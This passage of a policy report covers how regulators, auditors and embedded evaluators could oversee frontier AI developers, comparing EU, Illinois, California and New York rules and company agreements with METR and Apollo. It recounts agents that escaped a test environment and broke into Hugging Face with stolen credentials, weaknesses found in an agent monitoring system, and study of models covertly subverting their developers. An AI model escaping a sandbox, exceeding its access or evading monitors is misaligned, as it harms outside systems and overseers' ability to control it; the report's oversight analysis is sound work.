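In the case of the developer that ran its cyberattack test on one version of a model and released another, evaluators with the released version's weights could repeat the test and discover that the original result no longer held. The weights would not show why the company's internal auditors had missed the mismatch. Before it asks for access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing, safeguards and other internal procedures, and questions about the auditors would fit best there. But the act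 sets no specific fine for a developer that declines to talk, so the office might have to turn its questions into a formal request under Article 91.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with one during at least the previous 12 months. Such a link doesn't automatically rule an expert out, which is probably realistic when so few people can assess a frontier model. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt.

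### What the Commission can order, and what it can fine

After an investigation, the Commission can use Article 93 to order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. Article 93 does not list Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

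A weakness in internal oversight would not fit neatly into these categories. If officials learned that nobody at a company checks whether the released version of a model matches the tested one, they might struggle to show a serious systemic risk from that alone. American bank examiners now have similar trouble writing a finding about a weak process that hasn't caused a loss.

Binding commitments may be more useful. If a developer offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and end its case. A developer could promise, for example, that internal audit will compare the two versions at every release and report the result to the board. The Commission would have to agree that this counts as a measure against the risk, but it would not have to design the company's oversight. If the company broke its promise, the Commission could reopen any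 fining proceedings it had closed, which gives the company a reason to keep making the comparison after the case ends.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or disobeys an order. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

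The Commission can order interim measures without waiting for that process, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. Its powers are therefore strong in an emergency or when a developer clearly breaks the rules, but weaker when a safety committee meets regularly without ever asking difficult questions.

### Entering a developer's offices

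The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the Commission the power to enter buildings when it oversees AI systems. Articles 91 to 93 don't give it that power. The regulation put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would normally include a frontier developer's own chatbot. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

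During an inspection, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, and seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection requires. They can also question staff and record the answers. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. These powers come partly from a 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance, which allows unannounced visits. The AI Office must tell the national authority before an inspection but doesn't have to warn the company.

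Choosing companies at random would be harder to defend. The AI Office can use its powers before it opens a formal investigation, so it doesn't always need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. But in countries where officials need a court's permission to enter, the judge must check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the office suspects an infringement, and random selection would not be a good answer.

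These visits would also reveal less about a frontier developer than the list of powers suggests. If a company makes its release decisions in San Francisco, few or none of the people involved may work in its European offices. Remote inspection would help officials examine records, but it wouldn't let them walk into a meeting room. The officials would also be enforcing the rules for AI systems, and the most demanding of those rules, which cover high-risk uses, don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

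The AI Office may use information from a visit only for the purposes of the AI Act. The act also contains the rules for models, so evidence about a model that officials come across while inspecting a chatbot might support a separate case. A developer would probably go to court if it thought the office had planned the visit to find such evidence.

### What signing the code of practice changes

Signing the EU's code of practice gives Commission officials a clearer standard for judging a developer, but no extra right to inspect it. Officials can compare what the developer does with what it promised, including the division of responsibilities in Commitment 8. According to the European Commission's guidance for providers, signatories also send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office through a secure platform. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets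 its obligations.

Even if a developer is presumed to have met the code's Commitment 8, the law doesn't presume that it has complied with the AI Act. A recital to the 2026 regulation, which explains the lawmakers' reasoning, confirms that codes of practice create no such presumption. Providers can still rely on the code to explain how they comply, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

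Signing therefore makes a developer's internal oversight easier to examine. If a signatory has said that a board committee oversees severe risks, the Commission has a good reason to ask for the committee's papers. A company that hasn't signed could argue that such papers are irrelevant to its legal duties. Unfortunately, this gives a company with a weak board more reason not to sign.

### The first requests for information

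The Commission used its new power within a month, most likely sending the first requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date. It is by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, gives 29 August. That is too late for the first requests, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent them, though some requests may have followed later.

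Accounts also differ on whether companies had to answer. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the law lets a company decline to answer a simple request but not a request by formal decision. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. If the Commission sent the letters under Article 91, as Mondaq reports, companies had to reply despite the title.

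Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models and questions on copyright and training data to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, but Virkkunen's figures fit better with the total the Commission has confirmed.

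The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. Nemko sells assurance services, so it has an interest in drawing attention to outside evaluation, but Mondaq also lists that subject.

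The question about recommendations is the closest the Commission has come to asking about internal oversight. Evaluators often find problems, and the Commission wants to know whether the company then fixes them. A developer could answer by listing every recommendation with its owner, deadline and result, or it could send a few pages saying that it takes outside advice seriously. Officials can demand a fuller answer, but without a visit they would find it hard to check whether the fixes worked.

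Virkkunen said the Commission sent companies guidance with the requests on how to carry out an external evaluation, because advanced models are increasingly hard to assess. If developers follow the guidance, their evaluations should become easier to compare. The guidance could also set an unofficial standard before the EU has an official one.

In September, a Commission spokesman told companies it was high time to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments and in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. In October, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that both companies had received requests, as had several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Neither article reports a formal evaluation under Article 92 or a fine under the act.

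The Commission will also hear from people outside its staff. Mätzler reports that the AI Office launched a tool for whistleblowers, and the European Commission explains that companies that build products on a developer's model can complain if they think the developer has broken the rules. These channels matter more when officials can't visit, because an employee may know that a test was rushed even if the documents look complete.

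Staffing may limit what the Commission does with this information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned budget and staff inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 regulation now requires "adequate resources" for the office but doesn't specify a number. Ten sets of answers about safety are manageable, but checking them against logs and repeating the tests would take much more work.

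### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois has gone further than any other American state towards an outside check on AI developers' internal processes. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

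The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models, uses outside evaluators and governs itself. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, and developers must regularly send the state summaries of those risks. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives a deadline of 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

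From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. At the release rate Gomez and colleagues cite, a developer will release about five major models between the act's signing and that date.

The developer hires a private firm to conduct the audit, so it is a compulsory external review rather than an inspection. The act includes rules on the auditor's access, what the audit report contains, how long the developer keeps it, and its publication. It also exempts certain information from the state's freedom of information law, so the public may see less than the state does.

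The audit should cover internal oversight, because the framework has to describe internal governance and the auditor has to check compliance with it. An auditor could assess the company's internal controls by tracing a few decisions through them, or merely confirm that they are documented. Even a thorough audit could conclude that the company had faithfully followed a weak framework.

Independence is the other difficulty, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The state could re-check a sample of each auditor's work. Illinois's emergency management agency is already responsible for issuing guidance under the act and could use it to explain what a proper assessment of internal controls involves.

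The audit happens every year. The developer hires the auditor and can prepare, so the audit is neither random nor a surprise. Its main advantage over the EU's powers is that every large developer must undergo it, whether or not officials are worried or have time to look.

### What California and New York require

Illinois took most of its act from California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a common template, with similar definitions and thresholds. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

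SB 53 requires these companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any major change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

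The SB 53 rule most relevant to boards concerns whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees an anonymous way to report serious safety concerns. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so managers can't legally keep a reported concern from the board for long. But SB 53 doesn't provide for inspectors to check what directors do with the reports, and a board could note each one in its minutes and take no further action.

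New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners know how to question a board, which could be useful if the legislature ever gave them the power to examine AI developers in the same way.

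Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that, unlike Illinois, neither state requires an annual audit. Both rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification. That may be right, but one state's audit requirement, which hasn't started yet, is weak evidence of a trend.

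Two other California bills, both from 2025, dealt with who would check AI developers. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a public registry where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct by them. The registry might help a developer's board avoid auditors with poor records, but it would not by itself give auditors the right to inspect a developer.

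### California's suit against OpenAI

A state without inspectors can still investigate after an incident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack that July in which the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

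The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. No court has ruled on the allegations.

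Bonta's office also claims that the full extent of the problem is still unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. Outsiders can't tell whether the company withheld something important or the state asked for more than it was entitled to without seeing the questions and any replies.

If the lawsuit goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce internal messages and board papers, and can question executives under oath. Few regulators ever see evidence of this kind, which the state will need to prove its claim about the company's culture. A trial could therefore produce the most detailed public account so far of how a frontier developer oversees its own safety work.

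But this is a poor substitute for inspection. The state began its formal investigation after the attack. If the state is right that the attack was foreseeable, an inspector who had examined the test environment in June might have prevented it. The state also has a reason to look for evidence that supports its case, and OpenAI has an equally strong reason to disclose as little as the law allows. If companies expect lawsuits, their internal auditors may hesitate to write down a serious weakness, or managers may route safety reviews through lawyers to keep them confidential.

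### Powers and gaps

Other proposals, including a federal Frontier Act in the United States and independent audits in Australia, are not yet law and so give nobody a right of access. For now, a regulator that wanted to know whether a developer's board and internal auditors do their jobs would have to combine information obtained under the powers below.

| Law | Who may look, and at what | When, and with what notice | Standard | Sanction | On-site inspection, and the main gap |
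|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | The Commission and its experts; documents and the model itself | On request, with a deadline | The act; the code of practice for signatories | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | None. Document requests can be routine or random, but the act doesn't mention boards or internal audit |
| EU AI Act, systems | The AI Office; premises in the EU, records and staff | When the office considers it necessary; no advance notice required | The act's rules for systems | Fines; restriction or recall | Allowed, including unannounced visits. Random selection is doubtful, and the visits don't serve to enforce the model rules |
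| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires; compliance with the act | Every year from 2028, by arrangement | The act and the developer's own framework | Civil penalties | No inspection by officials. The audit is routine, but the developer chooses the auditor |
| California SB 53 | State officials; published policies, incident reports and risk summaries | When the developer files them | The act and the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | None. Nobody routinely checks the documents against practice |
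| New York RAISE Act | State officials; similar documents | When the developer files them, from 2027 | The act and the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None. The gap is the same as in California |
| Investigation by California's attorney general | State lawyers; documents and answers under subpoena | After a suspected violation | General law on nuisance and unfair business practices | Court orders and penalties | Not routine or random. It usually starts after the harm |

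## Outside evaluators and board committees under voluntary agreements

In September 2026, six American AI companies promised to set up internal checks on their safety controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. No law required this. Over the summer, several of them had disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Their response is useful evidence of what developers change under pressure without an inspection, but the pressure came from the incidents, the press, politicians and competitors at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated.

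### The Hugging Face incident and its outside review

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find information for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated alongside Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR published a detailed report in late August.

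The investigators had access to OpenAI's staff and to records of the agents' actions. They had so much material that they used other AI agents to search it for harmful actions. They acknowledged that this method had its own limits and biases, as *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) points out. An inspector who did the same would need to test the search, for example by planting known violations in the records and counting how many it found.

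METR has proposed extending such investigations to include interviews with employees and a study of the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These steps would examine internal oversight more directly, because somebody at the company approved the training and the test.

OpenAI held back some of its work after the incident. In August it said its largest planned run of one type of training was still on hold while smaller runs continued. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. No outside body had to agree that it was safe to resume.

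OpenAI was expanding the system that monitors its agents. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in it, and they found several. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, so a bank examiner would still consider the findings open.

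OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't say where it had done so. These publication terms were restrictive, but they were an improvement on those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of testing the model GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in that account.

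### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The two-page accord describes four layers of checks, summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed dates for some of these layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

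| Layer | What the Accord asks for | What the companies agreed in December | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and whether they act as people intend, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| | | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
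| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that staff fix problems | Aim to meet and review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates had passed by 4 December. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with outside evaluators, which may satisfy the part about an external auditor. It was too early to judge the rest.

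The layers resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The second layer may be new for several signatories, whose safety frameworks included no role for internal audit when Stelling and colleagues assessed them. If the new teams report directly to the board committee and are independent of the people who run the controls, they could become the internal audit function that Schuett found missing.

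The December milestones require less than the Accord does. A company can meet the first one by announcing a process before any control works. The committee only has to "aim" to meet, and a review of compliance with the Accord could consist of checking off the other milestones, without the directors discussing any release decisions.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit a developer, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but her criticism is correct. Without these definitions, two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

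Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. But Short and Toffel found such promises less reliable when regulators weren't watching closely or when regulators had made an explicit threat. The signatories faced no regular inspections, and they signed when there were calls for new laws and a federal investigation of the industry was already open.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements

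Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Both announcements followed promises in September to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access to systems and staff as an employee.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR, Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
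| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and tools like those of Anthropic's risk staff; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Six people with code, data, training results and some unreleased models, as needed for four agreed claims; approved employees only | METR studies OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire the inner workings of models, and Transluce OpenAI's own alignment tests |
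| Duration | No end date announced | Four months | A first phase, with longer work to follow |
| Payment | Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own money | No terms reported | No terms reported |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions | OpenAI removes confidential information before publication |
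| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Findings public, though Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Follow-up | Continuing access, and repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | A second stage within the pilot | OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed another test of the monitoring system |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the broader of the two, mainly because METR can write about the company's practices as well as its models. For example, METR could in principle report that a manager had ignored a warning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

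Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get much less access than METR, which in October was the only evaluator in the highest of the company's three access tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval before it publishes. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, which has experienced a failure of these controls.

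METR has shown how an evaluator without legal power can follow up. After reviewing a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version. In May, METR (2026) promised a further review if the revisions affected its opinion. In November it reviewed the same section of the August report, according to its list of updates. This resembles an inspector's second visit, except that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation each time.

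### Who pays the evaluators

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly after several changes, one of which was that they no longer depended on the plants they audited for their fees. METR is in a similar position if it funds its own work at Anthropic. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a developer's goodwill to stay funded. It could still lose its access, which may matter more to a research organisation than a fee.

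Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, economic and operational independence from the developer, enough access, and freedom to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that an independent evaluator should not, for example, own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would not meet that condition, and it would probably not meet Anthropic's own requirement of independence.

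Goodfire's staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) comments that this sounds more like contract work than assessment. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do valuable safety work, but a board that wanted an independent opinion on that training would need to ask someone else.

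### Apollo's terms

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. OpenAI's announcement lists the four claims it will assess:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- demanding tests do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

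The first of Apollo's two reports will cover training, and the second will cover the other three claims. Each will set out Apollo's methods and conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to hide evidence just because it is unfavourable.

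The rules on conversations are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team cut a safety test short to meet a deadline, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the test logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, without revealing the claim itself.

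These terms fall short of what Apollo Research had asked for. On 29 September it argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's. The next day it published its principles for embedded evaluation, which centre on assessing specific claims and reporting the results publicly. In a third post, on 1 October, it called for persistent, deep access. The pilot follows the principles on claims and public reports, but four months with selected employees is neither persistent access nor equivalent to an employee's. Apollo describes the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

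It was probably reasonable for Apollo to accept, since two public reports are better than none. But none of the four claims is about who approves a release or whether internal auditors do their job, so Apollo could complete both reports without speaking to a director.

### Criticism of the developers' control

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Several safety researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the November agreements didn't deliver it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what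 the evaluators are missing. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Neither point fully answers the objection, because an employee who wants to report a problem privately is unlikely to do so if the company has to approve the conversation.

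ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, and notes that California had sued the company the same week. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the Accord but clearly do not meet Altman's earlier promise. He still welcomes them because OpenAI chose credible evaluators without being forced to. If he is right, the Accord has given OpenAI a way to back away from Altman's stronger promise.

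Reuters reported in October that both companies had at first sought significant influence over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in negotiations. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic's terms, announced the next day, include some of these provisions.

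The companies reasonably fear leaks, because evaluators may move between competitors and are targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting who sees confidential material, as Apollo Research does under its published norms. The risk of leaks is a good reason to restrict copying and redact technical details, but a much weaker reason to prevent private conversations with staff.

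### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says he was told, without details or anything in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings to colleagues that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

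Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that all three dismissed researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It has not published details.

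Outsiders can't settle this dispute, and both sides could be partly right, because someone can share information for a good reason and still break a rule. But the dispute could damage external review whoever is right, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs may say less.

The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI hasn't ended the relationship, since the November announcement includes two further assessments by METR, but Korbak regards the announcement's limits on access as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

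On 8 October the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A board committee under the Accord would have to deal with letters like this. An inspector could ask whether the committee interviewed the researchers or saw the investigation's evidence, and whether it relied on a summary from the managers who had dismissed them.

### Too few evaluators

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* also reports. The Federal Reserve's teams had 15 to 20 people in 2014. METR's team has six, or one evaluator for more than 200 of the employees Anthropic had in 2025.

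In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, calls the agreement exactly the kind of oversight people have wanted. Both work for security companies, which could benefit from greater demand for outside testing. Krell is surely right that six people will miss things, but they could still learn a lot about internal oversight by following a few release decisions closely instead of trying to read everything.

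The same few organisations work for several developers. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI and has been looking into the incidents at both. It can compare them, but any blind spot in its methods would affect its work at both. It would also be hard to replace if a developer excluded it. The companies choose their evaluators, and no common rules protect those who write an unwelcome report, so evaluators work under what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls a lopsided power dynamic.

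More staff would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure results hold outside the specific settings in which evaluators test a model. This is another reason to have evaluators look at how a company makes decisions, since a sound release procedure would take this weakness in the tests into account.

### What an inspector could verify, and what could lapse

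Most of these changes leave records, and an inspector with legal access could check them.

| Change | What an inspector could check | How it could lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal checking team | Its staff, reporting line, reports and list of unresolved problems | Managers move its staff to product work |
| External auditor or evaluator | The contract, refused requests, and the draft and final reports | The contract ends, and the next one covers less |
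| Board committee | Papers, minutes and what happened to the problems it discussed | It meets once for the January milestone, then rarely |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Access logs, compared with those of Anthropic's own risk staff | The company adopts new tools and doesn't give METR access |
| Fixes to OpenAI's monitoring | A repeat of the evaluators' original tests | Engineers change the system and reopen a weakness |

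The European Commission could start on this now by asking for the contracts and lists of refused requests when it follows up on its first questions about outside evaluators.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo looks the most likely to lapse, because it ends after four months unless they renew it. Renewal will be easy while the Hugging Face incident is in the news and California's lawsuit continues, but harder after a quiet year, when an embedded team looks like an expense with no visible benefit. Anthropic's agreement has no announced end date, but Anthropic could narrow it without breaking any law. METR's right to publish offers some protection, since Anthropic would have to expect METR to tell the public.

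Outsiders could notice a gradual decline if evaluators described their working conditions in the same way each time. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes a checklist under which a report would state who the evaluator is, what the evaluation covered, which methods and resources it used, how the evaluator protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. If METR's 2027 report listed fewer interviews or a narrower scope than its 2026 report, readers could ask why without seeing any confidential material.

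The internal checking teams and board committees will produce no such public record unless the companies choose to publish one. Managers could halve a team's staff, or directors could stop asking it questions, and the company could still truthfully say that the team and the committee exist.

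## How inspections of AI developers could be designed and tested

Developers' agreements with outside evaluators can legally lapse, and several writers on AI policy have proposed more permanent arrangements. They disagree about which companies to inspect, how often, and whether officials or private firms should do it. Under any arrangement, an authority would also need to find out whether inspections improved the companies' own oversight, which is difficult with only about six companies to study.

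### Which companies to inspect

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending to determine whether it is covered. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Several laws instead set a threshold for the computing power that went into a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small model o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used less computing power than the usual legal threshold.

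Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals, and again before any major decision that could add serious risk, whatever it called that decision. The developer that retrained its model after the cyberattack test couldn't avoid scrutiny by claiming the retrained version was still the old model.

A developer might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms. They have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers. They concede that regulating the largest companies might not be enough then, but they think it would still be necessary because the most advanced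 models would carry risks of their own.

That is a good reason to start with the largest developers. Starting with them also limits what anyone can learn from an experiment, because Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States.

### Officials or private reviewers

Wills proposes a law that would forbid a company to train a model above a set amount of computing power unless it accepted supervisors. The supervisors would begin with regular reports from the company, ask for more information when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another, but if they found a serious risk they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

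Besides the danger of arbitrary decisions, the main objection to supervision is that companies can't always tell in advance what will satisfy their supervisors. Wills replies that detailed rules would soon be outdated, and that limiting the mandate to the most serious risks would keep supervisors from expanding their role. He also expects companies to cooperate in the hope of lighter oversight. But a company could volunteer plenty of harmless information and still hide important meeting minutes, so supervisors would have to choose for themselves some of the documents they read.

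Bennett would assign a permanent team to each developer. The team would read frequent reports and data from the company's own monitoring, and occasionally examine selected subjects in depth. Bennett accepts that this increases the risk of regulatory capture. The proposed remedies include rotation, waiting periods, and examinations of the same subject at several companies at once. The joint examinations look the most promising for AI, because an official who saw how several companies checked their releases would quickly notice if another didn't.

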